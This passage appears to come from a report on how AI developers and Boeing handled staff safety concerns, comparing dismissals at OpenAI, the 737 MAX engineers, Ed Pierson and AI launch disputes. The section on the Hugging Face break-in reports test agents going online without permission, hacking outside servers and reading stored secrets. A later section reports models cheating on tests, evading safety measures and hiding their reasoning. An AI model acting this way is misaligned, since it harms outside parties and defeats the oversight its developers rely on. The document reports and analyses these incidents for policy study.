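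The timing is suspicious but proves little, since executives often argue about launches. OpenAI would also have had a duty to investigate a discrimination complaint, whatever the accused executive thought of adult mode. A reviewer could start by checking whether anyone had complained about her before she objected to the launch, and how OpenAI had handled similar complaints against other executives.

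Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people, lost his job in 2024. He had written a memo arguing that the company wasn't protecting its models and methods well enough against espionage, especially by China, and he sent it to the board after a major security incident. According to his account in Zvi's *OpenAI #8*, HR gave him an official warning for this and told him that worrying about Chinese espionage was racist and unconstructive.

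OpenAI's main official reason for dismissing Aschenbrenner was a leak six months earlier, when he shared a brainstorming document with outside researchers. He says OpenAI told him that the security memo was the reason it was dismissing him rather than giving him a warning. OpenAI later told the New York Times that the concerns he had raised did not lead to his departure.

Aschenbrenner's account is unusual because the employer supposedly admitted the connection. If OpenAI had put that explanation in writing, he would have had strong evidence. Korbak had nothing in writing either. A developer could easily fix this by giving everyone it dismisses a written statement of which rule they broke, what they did and when. That would make it harder for managers to change the reason later, or for an employee who had leaked a model design to claim that nobody had explained the problem.

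### When raising a concern means sharing a secret

Aschenbrenner, Korbak and Balesni all got into trouble over information they had shared with outsiders. Such sharing is hard to avoid in safety work. The tester can't get an expert opinion on the broken filter without explaining how it fails, which the company may consider confidential. Even sending the raw results to a director could break a rule that limits those results to a particular team.

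The law protects only some of this sharing. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It doesn't clearly cover a tester who thinks a launch is lawful but dangerous. OpenAI lets staff report to outside authorities, but an evaluation nonprofit such as METR isn't one, so staff who talk to METR depend on the company's permission.

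Developers have good reasons to be strict. A rival could save years of work by copying a model's design, and someone who stole the model itself could remove its safeguards. OpenAI dismissed Korbak and his colleagues after one of its engineers was arrested, accused of bugging an executive meeting room, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026). After such an arrest, a company can't let each employee decide which secrets are safe to share. Outside evaluators may also work with its competitors.

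What it can do is write down what staff may share. In their letter, Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. A list for the tester's team might look like this:

| Information | Safety staff and directors | Approved outside experts | The public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal opinions about safety and published results | Yes | Yes | Yes |
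| The fact that a safeguard failed, and how often | Yes | Yes, with a note in the project log | Only with the company's agreement |
| A working method for beating the safeguard | People running the retest | With written approval | No |
| Model designs and the model itself | People with existing access | Only if a contract allows it | No |

Reports to government authorities and conversations with a lawyer need their own entry, because the law protects some of them whatever the company prefers.

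The list should also specify which messaging apps staff may use and how long they must keep messages. New restrictions should apply only after staff have received them, since the researchers' main complaint was that conduct "considered normal last month" had become grounds for dismissal. If someone promptly reports an honest mistake, as Wang says she did, the company shouldn't dismiss them for that mistake alone.

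No list will cover everything. Korbak and his colleagues wrote that OpenAI was still developing its policies during the Hugging Face investigation. While its policies are unfinished, a company could name one person who can approve a disclosure within the hour and record the decision. Korbak would then have had written permission for what he told METR, or OpenAI could have shown that he had exceeded it.

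### Reviewing a dismissal before it takes effect

A list of what staff may share wouldn't have helped Beiermeister, whose alleged misconduct had nothing to do with secrets. A developer also needs someone outside the management line to review any adverse action against a person who has recently raised a concern. Adverse action includes dismissal, demotion, a pay cut, a poor appraisal, and the loss of access or projects. The reviewer could be the person the board appointed to receive reports, or an outside employment lawyer the board committee hires.

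OpenAI's published process doesn't include such a review, and the manager who agrees on any discipline could be the one whose launch the employee opposed.

The reviewer would need answers to a few factual questions:

- Did the company record the problem before or after the person raised the concern?
- Who decided to search the person's laptop, messages or access records, and what prompted the search?
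- What happened to other people who did the same thing?
- Did anyone involved in the decision know about the concern or suspect who had raised it?

For the tester with files on a personal laptop, how the company treated colleagues who committed the same breach would probably matter most. If the company had given four of them a reminder, it would have to explain why the tester lost their job.

Reviewing dismissals and demotions only for people who have raised concerns can reveal who they are. A manager who tries to dismiss an engineer and learns that the case needs a special review will know that the engineer filed a report. The developer can avoid this by sending every proposed dismissal or demotion on its safety teams to the reviewer, who then privately checks whether the person has recently raised concerns. An anonymous reporter could use their report key to identify themselves to the reviewer.

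The developer also has to decide who bears the burden of proof. The employee can't see the manager's messages or other people's disciplinary records, so the burden should shift to the company once the employee shows that they raised a concern and suffered harm within, say, a year. The manager would then have to show that the company would have taken the same action if the employee hadn't raised the concern. SB 53 already shifts the burden in court for protected reports. An internal rule could do the same for concerns about lawful but unsafe launches, and could give the employee an answer in days instead of years.

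This would still let managers dismiss poor performers. Suppose the tester had missed deadlines in March and April, received two written warnings and then objected to a launch in May. The warnings predate the objection, so the reviewer could approve a dismissal in June within a day. If the tester had five good appraisals and then a terrible one in June, the manager would have much more to explain. OpenAI excludes "honest feedback or performance management" from its definition of retaliation. Managers need that freedom, but a manager who wanted to punish the tester would also call the punishment performance management. OpenAI could limit the exclusion to actions it would have taken even if the employee hadn't raised a concern.

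Shifting the burden of proof to the company helps less when the company discovers a serious breach after someone raises a concern. If someone objected to a launch on Monday and copied a model to a private server on Tuesday, the company could easily prove that it would have dismissed anyone for that. Security staff can't wait for a review while someone may be stealing a model. They should be able to suspend the person's access immediately. The person should stay on full pay, and the reviewer should have five business days to examine the evidence.

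Retaliation can also come long after the launch. If OpenAI follows up on a misconduct case, it does so within 45 days of the case ending, which is too early to catch retaliation in appraisals and bonuses if those come once a year. OpenAI describes no such check for AI safety concerns. Compliance could check after three months and again after twelve, comparing the person's rating, pay, projects and access with the previous year's and with their teammates'. It should look at records as well as ask the person, because people don't always know which meetings their manager has left them out of.

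### Criticism, equity and legal advice

People who leave after a dispute may still want to warn others about a model. A non-disparagement clause can stop them even if they reveal no secrets, as former OpenAI staff found in 2024. In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised that such clauses would not prevent people from raising safety concerns in public or from revealing that the clauses existed. Version 3.4 still limits these clauses for employees, candidates and former employees. The main part of OpenAI's policy on raising concerns doesn't mention them.

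Limits on non-disparagement clauses don't lift the duty of confidentiality. A former tester could write that the company launched against their advice with a weak filter, but probably not that the filter failed six times out of ten. The company could then dismiss the criticism as vague. It could partly solve this problem by publishing its safeguard test results, which anyone could then discuss.

Equity also gives a company leverage over employees, since shares can make up much of their wealth. A promise not to cancel vested shares is a good start, but shares in a private company are hard to sell outside company-organised sales. A former employee could keep every share and still lose out if excluded from the next sale. The equity agreement should therefore bar the company from cancelling someone's shares, forcing a buyback at a low price or excluding them from a sale because they raised a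 concern.

Unvested shares need a different rule. If the company dismisses the tester a month before a large block vests, it could set the block aside until the reviewer decides whether the dismissal was retaliation. Otherwise the company might save a lot of money by dismissing the tester before the shares vest.

Few employees can work out their legal position alone. AIWI recommends checking confidentiality, employment, severance and equity agreements before reporting. It also helps insiders find free legal support and offers defence grants. Developers could pay for legal advice too, for example by funding ten hours with a lawyer the employee chooses. An outside administrator should handle the payments so that the company doesn't learn who asked for help.

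A company can benefit from paying for a lawyer to advise a tester who objects to a release, even though the tester may become its opponent. The lawyer could prevent a leak by telling the tester that a disclosure would be illegal, or that they can safely report inside the company. The lawyer can also help the tester date their evidence and record the concern properly, which makes a later dispute easier for both sides to settle.

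### What a court would enforce

Employees usually can't enforce a company policy. According to AIWI, internal policies create enforceable rights only if they explicitly say so and the employment contract doesn't disclaim them. American technology companies typically employ people "at will", meaning they can dismiss someone without giving a reason unless a law or contract forbids it. Anthropic calls its RSP voluntary, so a former employee may not be able to sue over a breach of it alone.

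| Measure | As a company policy | What a court could enforce |
|---|---|---|
| List of permitted sharing | A promise, though written permission would be useful evidence | The list, if the employment contract includes it; legal protection for some reports to authorities and lawyers |
| Independent review of adverse action | A promise | The review, if the contract requires it |
| Shifting the burden of proof | A promise about internal reviews | The rule in SB 53 or the EU Directive, if the report qualifies |
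| Follow-up checks | A promise, and OpenAI says only that it "may" make them | Usually nothing |
| Limits on non-disparagement | A promise, as in the RSP | An exception in the signed agreement; SB 53's ban on contracts that block covered employees' protected reports |
| Protection of vested equity | A promise, if it appears only in a policy or email | The terms of the equity agreement |
| Paid legal advice | A promise | Payment, if the contract guarantees it |

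A developer can turn most of these promises into rights by putting them in its contracts. Its lawyers will probably object, fairly, that employees could then sue over every late form or missed check. The developer could therefore start with written reasons for dismissal, independent review and protection of equity. These would have given Korbak a statement he could answer, and Beiermeister a reviewer who didn't report to the people she had opposed. The contract could also set a fixed penalty, such as six months' pay, for skipping the review. The employee could then claim the money by showing that no review took place, without proving why the company dismissed them.

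## Boeing's 737 MAX: concerns raised under schedule pressure

Boeing staff raised several serious concerns about the 737 MAX while designing and building it. Some got an answer within days, and work continued on schedule. Two of the aircraft then crashed. The fullest account is the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), for which investigators collected an estimated 600,000 pages of records. Democratic staff wrote it, and the committee's Republicans called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) and an international panel of aviation regulators also criticised how Boeing had assessed the software behind the crashes.

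Boeing designed the 737 MAX to compete with a new Airbus model. The MAX's larger engines made it handle differently near a stall, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor near the nose indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved a surface on the tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two of these angle-of-attack (AOA) sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor set off MCAS on Lion Air flight 610. The software pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots tried to counter it, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea. On 10 March 2019, a false sensor reading set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed six minutes after take-off. The two crashes killed 346 people.

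### The engineers who asked about MCAS

Boeing engineers had asked about most parts of this failure years earlier, usually by emailing colleagues.

| Date | Concern | Reply | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | In a simulator, a test pilot took more than 10 seconds to react to an unwanted MCAS activation and found the outcome "catastrophic". An engineer asked two test pilots whether Boeing should rate the failure that way. | Boeing kept the lower rating, "hazardous", assuming that trained crews would react in about four seconds. | Six internal documents repeated the 10-second finding from 2015 to 2018. The committee found no sign that anyone told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). |
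| December 2015 | An engineer asked, "Are we vulnerable to single AOA sensor failures with the MCAS implementation"? | Boeing ultimately dismissed the concern. | MCAS went into service using one sensor at a time. |
| 15 June 2016 | An engineer asked what would happen if the sensor gave a faulty reading. | A colleague wrote that "MCAS shuts down immediately". | It did not shut down in either crash. |
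| 16 June 2016 | An engineer asked whether repeated MCAS activation was a safety issue. | A colleague thought not, except that a pilot fighting it could end up "in a large mistrim". | This happened on both flights. |

In March 2016 Boeing also made MCAS much stronger, letting it act at lower speeds and move the tail surface by up to 2.5 degrees instead of 0.6. The engineer who asked about the single sensor in December 2015 was asking about a weaker system than the one Boeing eventually sold, so any reassurance based on the old design needed checking again.

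The June questions followed a flight on 13 June 2016, when a test pilot noticed MCAS undoing his adjustments. Boeing logged the problem in its "squawk" system, which tracks each fault until someone resolves it. Participants in a review meeting closed the matter on 22 June. According to the minutes, the adjustment problem had an "easy fix" and involved "no real requirement violation". The participants also discussed a false sensor reading and concluded that other systems would react to it too, that the effect of MCAS was "small in comparison", and that Boeing didn't need to redesign MCAS.

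Boeing later told the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee that its experts and pilots had expected crews to manage repeated activation with familiar techniques. This expectation had some basis, since another crew had landed the same aircraft safely with the same fault the day before the Lion Air crash. But they did so because a third pilot, who happened to be travelling in the cockpit, recognised what was happening. The NTSB found that Boeing had never tested how pilots would respond to all the alarms a failed sensor would set off at once.

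Boeing logged the June concern, held a meeting about it and answered it within nine days, which is all the time the tester with the broken filter has. But the people at the meeting settled it by discussion. They could have put a crew in a simulator, failed one sensor with every alarm sounding, and timed the crew's response. A dissent form with a field for what result would settle the dispute might have led them to that test.

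These engineers look more obviously right in hindsight than they were at the time, because investigators already knew what had caused the crashes when they searched Boeing's emails. Engineers on a new aircraft ask thousands of questions, and nobody has counted how many equally worrying ones their colleagues answered correctly. The record shows that a colleague's confident reply is a poor substitute for a test, but it doesn't show that a company should stop work whenever an engineer is worried.

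### Boeing employees acting for the regulator

The FAA might have caught the problem, but it relied on Boeing's own staff for much of the checking. American law lets the agency delegate certification work to a manufacturer's employees, whom it called authorised representatives when it certified the MAX. These employees know the design in detail, and regulators in other countries delegate such work too. In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks on the MAX to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before it certified the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91. Boeing had about 1,500 authorised representatives, and the international panel counted 24 FAA engineers in the office overseeing the company.

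The FAA used to appoint individual representatives, who dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. Under the newer system, Boeing appointed and managed the representatives, and their concerns passed through Boeing managers and advisers before reaching the FAA. The change spared the agency's engineers many questions. But one engineer who had worked under both systems told the Seattle Times that representatives used to know they would "lose our livelihood" if they didn't decide as the FAA would, and that this check was gone.

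The engineer who asked about the single sensor in December 2015 was an authorised representative, but raised it in an internal Boeing email. At least four representatives prepared, reviewed, approved or received the documents recording the 10-second reaction. The committee found several cases in which representatives didn't pass important safety information to the FAA because no rule required them to. In 2013 a representative had approved a plan to describe MCAS outside the company as an addition to an existing system. Staff had warned that if Boeing emphasised that MCAS was new, "there may be greater certification and training impact".

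Boeing says it told the FAA about the stronger version of MCAS many times, and that agency staff saw it operate in test flights. But the international panel found that some certification documents still described the earlier version. After the Lion Air crash, FAA staff drafted a review that identified gaps in what Boeing had told them but no "noncompliances". An employee who had reported a breach of the rules might therefore have lost the argument, even though the aircraft was dangerous.

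### What the 39% and the 29% measure

In November 2016 Boeing surveyed the employees who did this delegated work, and more than 520 responded. Of these, 39% perceived potential "undue pressure", and 29% were concerned about the consequences of reporting it. DeFazio and Larsen, the Democrats who led the House investigation, gave both figures in a letter to colleagues. Fortune (2019) misreported the 29% as the share of engineers who felt pressure over the work they certified for the FAA. The committee sometimes wrote that 39% had "experienced" undue pressure, which is a stronger claim than that they perceived potential pressure.

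Among the 39%, four in five had encountered more than one such situation. Respondents mentioned heavy workloads, schedules and the confusion of working for Boeing while representing the FAA. But Bloomberg reported that the survey covered employees working on a range of airliners, so it doesn't show how much pressure was specific to the MAX. If Boeing already had about 1,500 representatives in 2016, only about a third of them answered.

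Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, emphasised a different result in his testimony to Congress, that 97% understood how to report undue pressure. *From WSJ*, a forum post that reproduces part of a Wall Street Journal article, adds that more than 80% were confident that procedures existed to deal with such pressure. These results are compatible with the 29%, because an employee can know how to report pressure and believe that the company has a procedure for handling it, yet still expect to suffer for using that procedure.

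### Ed Pierson asks Boeing to stop the line

Ed Pierson took his concerns much further up the company. He was a senior manager at the factory in Renton, Washington, where Boeing assembled the MAX, and had once commanded a naval squadron. In his testimony to the House committee, *Statement of Edward F. Pierson* (2019), he described the state of the factory in 2018 as "alarming".

On 9 June 2018 Pierson emailed Scott Campbell, who ran the 737 programme. He wrote that 38 unfinished aircraft were standing outside the factory, that the workforce was exhausted, and that schedule pressure was leading employees to bypass established processes, whether they realised it or not. He added that, for the first time in his life, he was hesitant to put his family on a Boeing aircraft. He asked Campbell to shut down the production line temporarily so that workers could safely finish those aircraft.

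Campbell replied early the next morning. He agreed that quality came before schedule and that people shouldn't come to work tired, but he didn't respond to the request to stop the line. It took Pierson more than five weeks and another email to get a meeting. By his account, he told Campbell that the military would halt operations if it saw such signs, and Campbell answered that the military "is not a profit-making organization". Campbell wrote afterwards that he was already taking action but didn't list specific measures. Boeing kept raising production, from 47 aircraft a month towards 52, and Pierson retired early in August.

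Stopping the line would have been expensive because about 600 suppliers made parts for the MAX and airlines were waiting for their aircraft. The Seattle Times reported that September that managers had refused other workers' requests for a pause because of the effect on suppliers, airlines and Boeing's share price. But Campbell had cheaper options, such as sending inspectors from another programme to examine several of the unfinished aircraft and compare the work with the records. If they found no problems, he could have shown Pierson the results.

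After the Lion Air crash, Pierson wrote to Muilenburg, and a company lawyer called him about three weeks later. On 19 February 2019 Pierson sent a detailed letter to every member of Boeing's board. Nobody replied. After the Ethiopian Airlines crash 19 days later, he wrote to the directors again and received no reply. He and his lawyers also sent letters to the FAA, the NTSB and the Secretary of Transportation. The FAA interviewed him only after members of Congress from both parties pressed it to at a public hearing in December 2019.

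Muilenburg testified that Boeing had looked into Pierson's concerns, added quality checks and given him information about some of the issues. Pierson says he never received that information. Muilenburg confirmed that Boeing hadn't changed its production rate in response.

The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee found no evidence that the production problems Pierson identified had contributed to either crash. Boeing made the same point in a statement quoted in Engineering News' *Retired Boeing manager will testify on 737 Max production fears*, and Pierson acknowledged that he knew of no specific production fault behind the crashes. It would therefore be wrong to say he predicted them. But this doesn't excuse the response he got, because in June 2018 Campbell had a detailed report from an experienced manager and no good evidence that it was mistaken.

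Pierson needed an answer from someone who wasn't responsible for the production target. Boeing's directors could have given him one, and he had no trouble reaching them. A direct line to the board is therefore of little use unless a particular director has to reply. A stronger ban on retaliation would also have done little for Pierson, because retaliation doesn't seem to have been his problem.

### Curtis Ewbank and the rejected safety system

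Curtis Ewbank, a Boeing engineer, filed an internal ethics complaint only in 2019, after both crashes. It concerned synthetic airspeed, a system that estimates an aircraft's speed from other data, such as satellite position and wind, when the usual instruments fail. Boeing already used the system on the 787, and it could also help pilots notice a failed angle-of-attack sensor.

According to press accounts of the complaint, engineers had proposed the synthetic airspeed system to managers three times, and managers had rejected it because of its cost and possible effect on pilot training. Boeing was determined to let pilots of the previous 737 switch to the MAX without simulator training. In a 2013 email, a Boeing technical pilot warned that making synthetic airspeed standard would probably jeopardise that goal. A year later, an internal Boeing document recommended the system for the 737 anyway.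 The Seattle Times reported that Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, made the final decision against it. Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the MAX programme, told investigators that he first learned of the proposal from the news.

Ewbank wrote in his complaint that "the fear of retaliation is high, despite all official assurances". The House committee doesn't describe any reply to the complaint. In June 2020 he took the matter to a Senate committee, and wrote that his manager had said "People have to die before Boeing will change things" when arguing against the system in 2015.

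If the manager did say that, it was appalling, but rejecting the system wasn't necessarily misconduct. Aircraft makers turn down many features that would make an aircraft somewhat safer. The House committee thought synthetic airspeed might have given the Lion Air pilots another clue, but the Ethiopian Airlines pilots correctly diagnosed the fault without it and still crashed. An ethics investigator could reasonably conclude that managers had broken no rule. The engineers needed an independent technical review in 2014, when Boeing could still have added the system before the MAX carried passengers.

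### Repairs since 2019

In December 2020 Congress passed a law that barred manufacturers from interfering with employees who do the FAA's work. It also extended whistleblower protection to aircraft manufacturers' staff. But eight months later, Stars and Stripes (2021) reported that the FAA had identified new concerns about the independence of the Boeing employees who do its work.

Boeing had meanwhile introduced Speak Up, an internal system that lets staff report safety and quality concerns, anonymously if they prefer. In February 2024, a panel of outside experts that the 2020 law had required the FAA to convene published its review of Boeing's safety culture, after more than 250 interviews. The panel found that employees were confused about Boeing's different reporting systems and questioned whether the systems ensured open communication and protected them from retaliation. Boeing had reorganised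 its delegated staff so that managers had fewer opportunities to interfere with them, but the panel warned that managers could still retaliate through pay decisions and the rankings that determine who gets furloughed.

Seven weeks before the panel published its report, a door plug, which fills an unused exit, blew out of a nearly new Alaska Airlines MAX. Nobody died. Workers at the Renton factory had opened the plug for a repair, then closed it without refitting the four bolts that secured it. They hadn't recorded the removal, so the missing bolts went unnoticed. In June 2025 the NTSB blamed Boeing for failing to give factory staff the training, guidance and oversight they needed to follow its process for removing parts. It also faulted the FAA's oversight. The accident was unrelated to MCAS, but Pierson had described the same kind of failure at Renton, with employees bypassing an established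 process.

After the accident, the FAA capped MAX production at 38 aircraft a month. This was closer to what Pierson had asked for in 2018 than anything Boeing did at the time. Boeing said Speak Up reports rose more than 500% in early 2024 compared with a year earlier. Staff may have trusted the system more, or had more to worry about after the accident.

Pressure on delegated staff may not have gone away either. In September 2025 the FAA proposed $3.1 million in fines against Boeing for alleged violations between September 2023 and February 2024. According to the agency, a Boeing employee had pressed a member of the delegated unit to sign off on a MAX so that the company could meet its delivery schedule, although the member had found that the aircraft didn't meet the standards. Even so, the FAA evidently thought Boeing had improved, because later that month it let the company resume issuing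 some final safety certificates for individual MAX and 787 aircraft, alternating weekly with the agency's own inspectors.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

Schedule pressure is the most obvious parallel with AI. Managers on the MAX programme put a countdown clock in the conference room where they held their reviews, which Leverkuhn called "an excitement generator". A planned launch date can have much the same effect on an AI developer. But the MAX case suggests that more time alone wouldn't be enough. Boeing had almost 15 months between the question about the single sensor and the aircraft's certification. The tester with the broken filter has nine days, but even 15 months wouldn't help if nobody reran the test.

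AI developers also depend on their own staff to check their products, even more than Boeing did. Boeing's authorised representatives had a legal duty to act for the FAA, whereas an AI evaluator employed by a developer usually works only for the developer. Concerns can end up with the people responsible for the problem, as when Pierson complained about the production schedule to the man in charge of it. The same may happen to an AI tester who raises a concern about a filter, if a compliance team asks the filter's designers whether it works.

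Aviation, unlike AI, has a mature regulator that can stop a product. The MAX couldn't carry passengers without a certificate, and the FAA grounded it for 20 months after the second crash. No American agency has to certify an AI model before its release. Pierson could write to the FAA, though it responded slowly, and pilots can report hazards to NASA's neutral system. An AI tester has fewer places outside the company to report a concern, so a weak internal channel does more damage at an AI developer than at an aircraft maker.

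Aviation engineers also share standards for failure. The FAA defines a "catastrophic" failure as one expected to kill several people, normally with the loss of the aircraft, and under its guidance no single component's failure should cause one. Boeing rated an MCAS failure as hazardous rather than catastrophic, so it didn't have to add a second sensor. AI developers have no comparable standard for how often a cyberattack filter may fail, so each sets its own limit.

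An AI launch can be easier to defend than Boeing's because a developer that runs a model on its own servers can repair a filter or withdraw the model within hours, whereas Boeing had to redesign MCAS and airlines had to retrain their pilots. This is a fair argument for releasing a model with a minor flaw and fixing it later, but not if anyone can download the model's weights or if the flaw could do great harm in a few hours. A low failure rate in testing is also less reassuring for AI, because people deliberately search for ways around a filter, while a sensor fails by accident.

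Investigators may also learn less from AI failures. Each MAX crash left wreckage and flight recordings, and the two crashes were similar enough for investigators to identify MCAS quickly. If a criminal used a model to plan a cyberattack, the victim might never find out which model had helped, and the developer might never connect the attack to the tester's warning.

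## When AI staff go to regulators or the press over a launch

Ed Pierson took his concerns to his managers, Boeing's directors and the aviation authorities before he testified to Congress. AI staff have also taken objections outside their companies, usually after the product had launched or the harm had occurred. Useful points of comparison between their cases are what they raised inside the company, who heard it, what answer they got, why they went outside and what changed.

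### Bard, Copilot Designer and GPT-4o

In February 2023 a Google employee told colleagues in an internal message group that Bard, its new chatbot, was "worse than useless: please do not launch". Nearly 7,000 people saw the note, according to Bloomberg, which interviewed 18 current and former staff. When other testers asked Bard how to land a plane, it gave advice that would have led to a crash. Members of Google's AI governance team submitted a risk evaluation in which they concluded that Bard wasn't ready. Bloomberg's sources said that Jen Gennai, who led the team, overruled it. Gennai said she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed the analysis to senior leaders, who approved a limited, experimental launch with disclaimers.

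It is unclear from the two accounts whether those leaders saw the reviewers' own conclusion. It would be clear if Google had attached a documented dissent to the file. Bard had been open to the public for four weeks when Bloomberg published its story in April, and Google kept it open afterward.

Shane Jones, an engineering manager at Microsoft, tested the company's image generator, Copilot Designer, in his own time. In December 2023 he reported to Microsoft what he believed was a way around the safety filters of DALL-E 3, the OpenAI model behind the tool. Microsoft referred him to OpenAI. When he heard nothing back, he posted an open letter to OpenAI's board on LinkedIn, then deleted it because Microsoft's lawyers told him to. He wrote to members of Congress in January 2024, and to Microsoft's board and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, in March.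 By then he had spent three months asking Microsoft to withdraw the tool until it had better safeguards, or at least to stop rating the app as suitable for everyone.

Microsoft and OpenAI both said that the technique Jones first reported didn't get past their filters, so that finding may have been weaker than he thought. But when CNBC's reporters tried his later prompts, they also got violent and sexualised pictures. Microsoft responded within days of CNBC's story, though mostly to the examples the story had printed. It blocked several of the prompts, but the tool stayed available and CNBC could still get violent images by asking for something else.

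In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had compressed its safety tests of GPT-4o into a week to meet a May launch date. One of the Post's sources said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI replied that it hadn't cut corners, though it acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. The Post described pressure on the testers rather than a formal objection, so it's hard to say which internal route failed, if any did.

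Senator Chuck Grassley cited the rushed tests in a letter to Altman that August. But according to Longterm Wiki, the records he requested concerned non-disclosure agreements, employees' requests to disclose information, and investigations by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Producing those records would not give testers more time. The Financial Times reported that by the following April, OpenAI was giving testers just days with its latest models.

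### The emails before the Hugging Face break-in

The 2026 case with the best evidence involves a test rather than a launch. Months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, two employees emailed top executives with concerns about how the company monitored its newest models during testing. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), published on 29 September, drew partly on those messages. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said OpenAI added no security protocols, according to the text Business Standard carried under the same title.

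OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the company took every safety report seriously and had internal channels for raising concerns, according to *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the story. He added that OpenAI had slowed some of its AI work, and he accepted that it needed to improve its safety work faster. In 杨's account, Pusateri didn't dispute the emails or the executives' answer.

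*OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) summarises an August technical report in which OpenAI had already described other missed warnings. Around the end of May, an internal team saw agents going online without permission and using an improvised message board. On 27 June a security tool flagged the same message board, but the staff on call decided they didn't need to stop the test. In July the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI. The company wrote that, with hindsight, some of the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

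This partly supports the two employees. The problem was partly a lack of monitoring, but also that the people who saw the alerts let the test continue. Better monitoring might still have helped a lot. According to Constantin, OpenAI said in October that when it replayed the incident, its new monitors flagged the break-in more than 30 hours ahead. But an attack is easier to catch once you have studied it, and models from Anthropic and Meta also hacked real systems during tests. The emails warned of a general weakness, which falls short of predicting the break-in.

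By late August, the break-in had already led OpenAI to pause some model work and delay its Astra model, so the disclosure seems to have changed little at the company. But Congress did learn something new from the story. OpenAI had written to Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, on 31 August without mentioning the employees' warnings, according to the letter that he and 19 colleagues sent in October.

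OpenAI's published process makes it doubtful that the two employees would have done better with a formal report, as Pusateri's point about internal channels might suggest. The executives had already read and answered the warning, so Compliance could have treated the matter as a business decision and closed the review. The employees' best argument would have been that the Safety Advisory Group or the board's safety committee hadn't heard about the problem.

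The case also shows why a concern channel should open well before launch, since these models caused harm before they went on sale.

Employees warned OpenAI's leaders and board for years, starting before ChatGPT launched in 2022, that the company's security was too lax, according to the five people quoted in AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). For example, anyone with access to the company's code could see the technical details of many projects unrelated to their own work. Some staff came to think that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security. OpenAI said it invests heavily in security and keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate, tightly controlled stores.

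By these accounts, the board gave the staff a hearing, which many whistleblowers don't get. Like Pierson, they didn't get the result they wanted. In August 2026, after the break-in, the executive in charge of a new security effort moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security infrastructure. That suggests OpenAI could have done much more earlier. However, the staff who complained in 2022 were worried about spies and outside hackers, and the models of that time couldn't have done what the agents did in July.

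### Unreleased models and the race between companies

In November the complaint was broader. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, who said many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful unreleased models. Some wanted to keep such models inside the companies, and some wanted to stop training new ones.

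The sources' reasons were partly technical. Developers train models by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models get better at earning the reward by cheating, including by getting around safety measures. Researchers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch bad intentions, but the sources said the most advanced internal models sometimes hide that reasoning or write a cover story. The sources also feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

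An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic pointed to a delay in training a recent model and said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Anthropic's point is a good answer to staff who want to keep models internal, since an internal research model was the main cause of the Hugging Face break-in, but it's a weaker answer to staff who want to stop training.

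This is the only case here in which people spoke up before a release. It's too early to tell whether this changed any decisions, and both companies had taken the steps they mentioned before the story came out. It's also unclear how many employees "many" means. Because the interviews were anonymous, we can't tell whether the two dozen sources represent a majority of the safety researchers or a small group of friends.

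Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic in September 2026 after four months, gave up his equity and wrote on X, under his own name, that AI developers sincerely think their technology could wipe out humanity before the decade is over (Solender, 2026, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*). He accused OpenAI and Anthropic of racing ahead irresponsibly. Reuters' *'AI could kill all humans'* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, a scientist who still worked at Anthropic, publicly called him "correct". Coxon was trying to get people outside the industry to take the danger seriously, rather than revealing something Anthropic had forbidden its staff to say.

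Coxon partly succeeded. Dozens of members of Congress called for action, including Republicans who rarely speak about AI. But Solender found little urgency among the leaders who decide which bills get a vote, and the House had four working days left before the election. One senior Democrat said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong." New York City moved faster, and its council speaker invited Coxon to testify at an October hearing on a package of AI bills, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026).

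### The cases side by side

| Case | What staff raised inside, and with whom | Answer | Why it went outside | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bard, 2023 | Reviewers told the head of AI governance that it wasn't ready; testers posted warnings | Leaders approved a limited launch | Staff thought Google was rushing | No clear change; Bard stayed public |
| Copilot Designer, 2023–24 | Jones asked Microsoft to withdraw the tool or change its rating | Microsoft sent him to OpenAI; its lawyers had him delete an open letter | Three months without the changes he wanted | Microsoft blocked some prompts |
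| GPT-4o, 2024 | Testers felt pressed for time; no formal objection reported | OpenAI said it cut no corners | Sources thought the safety process had failed | A senator's letter; later tests were shorter still |
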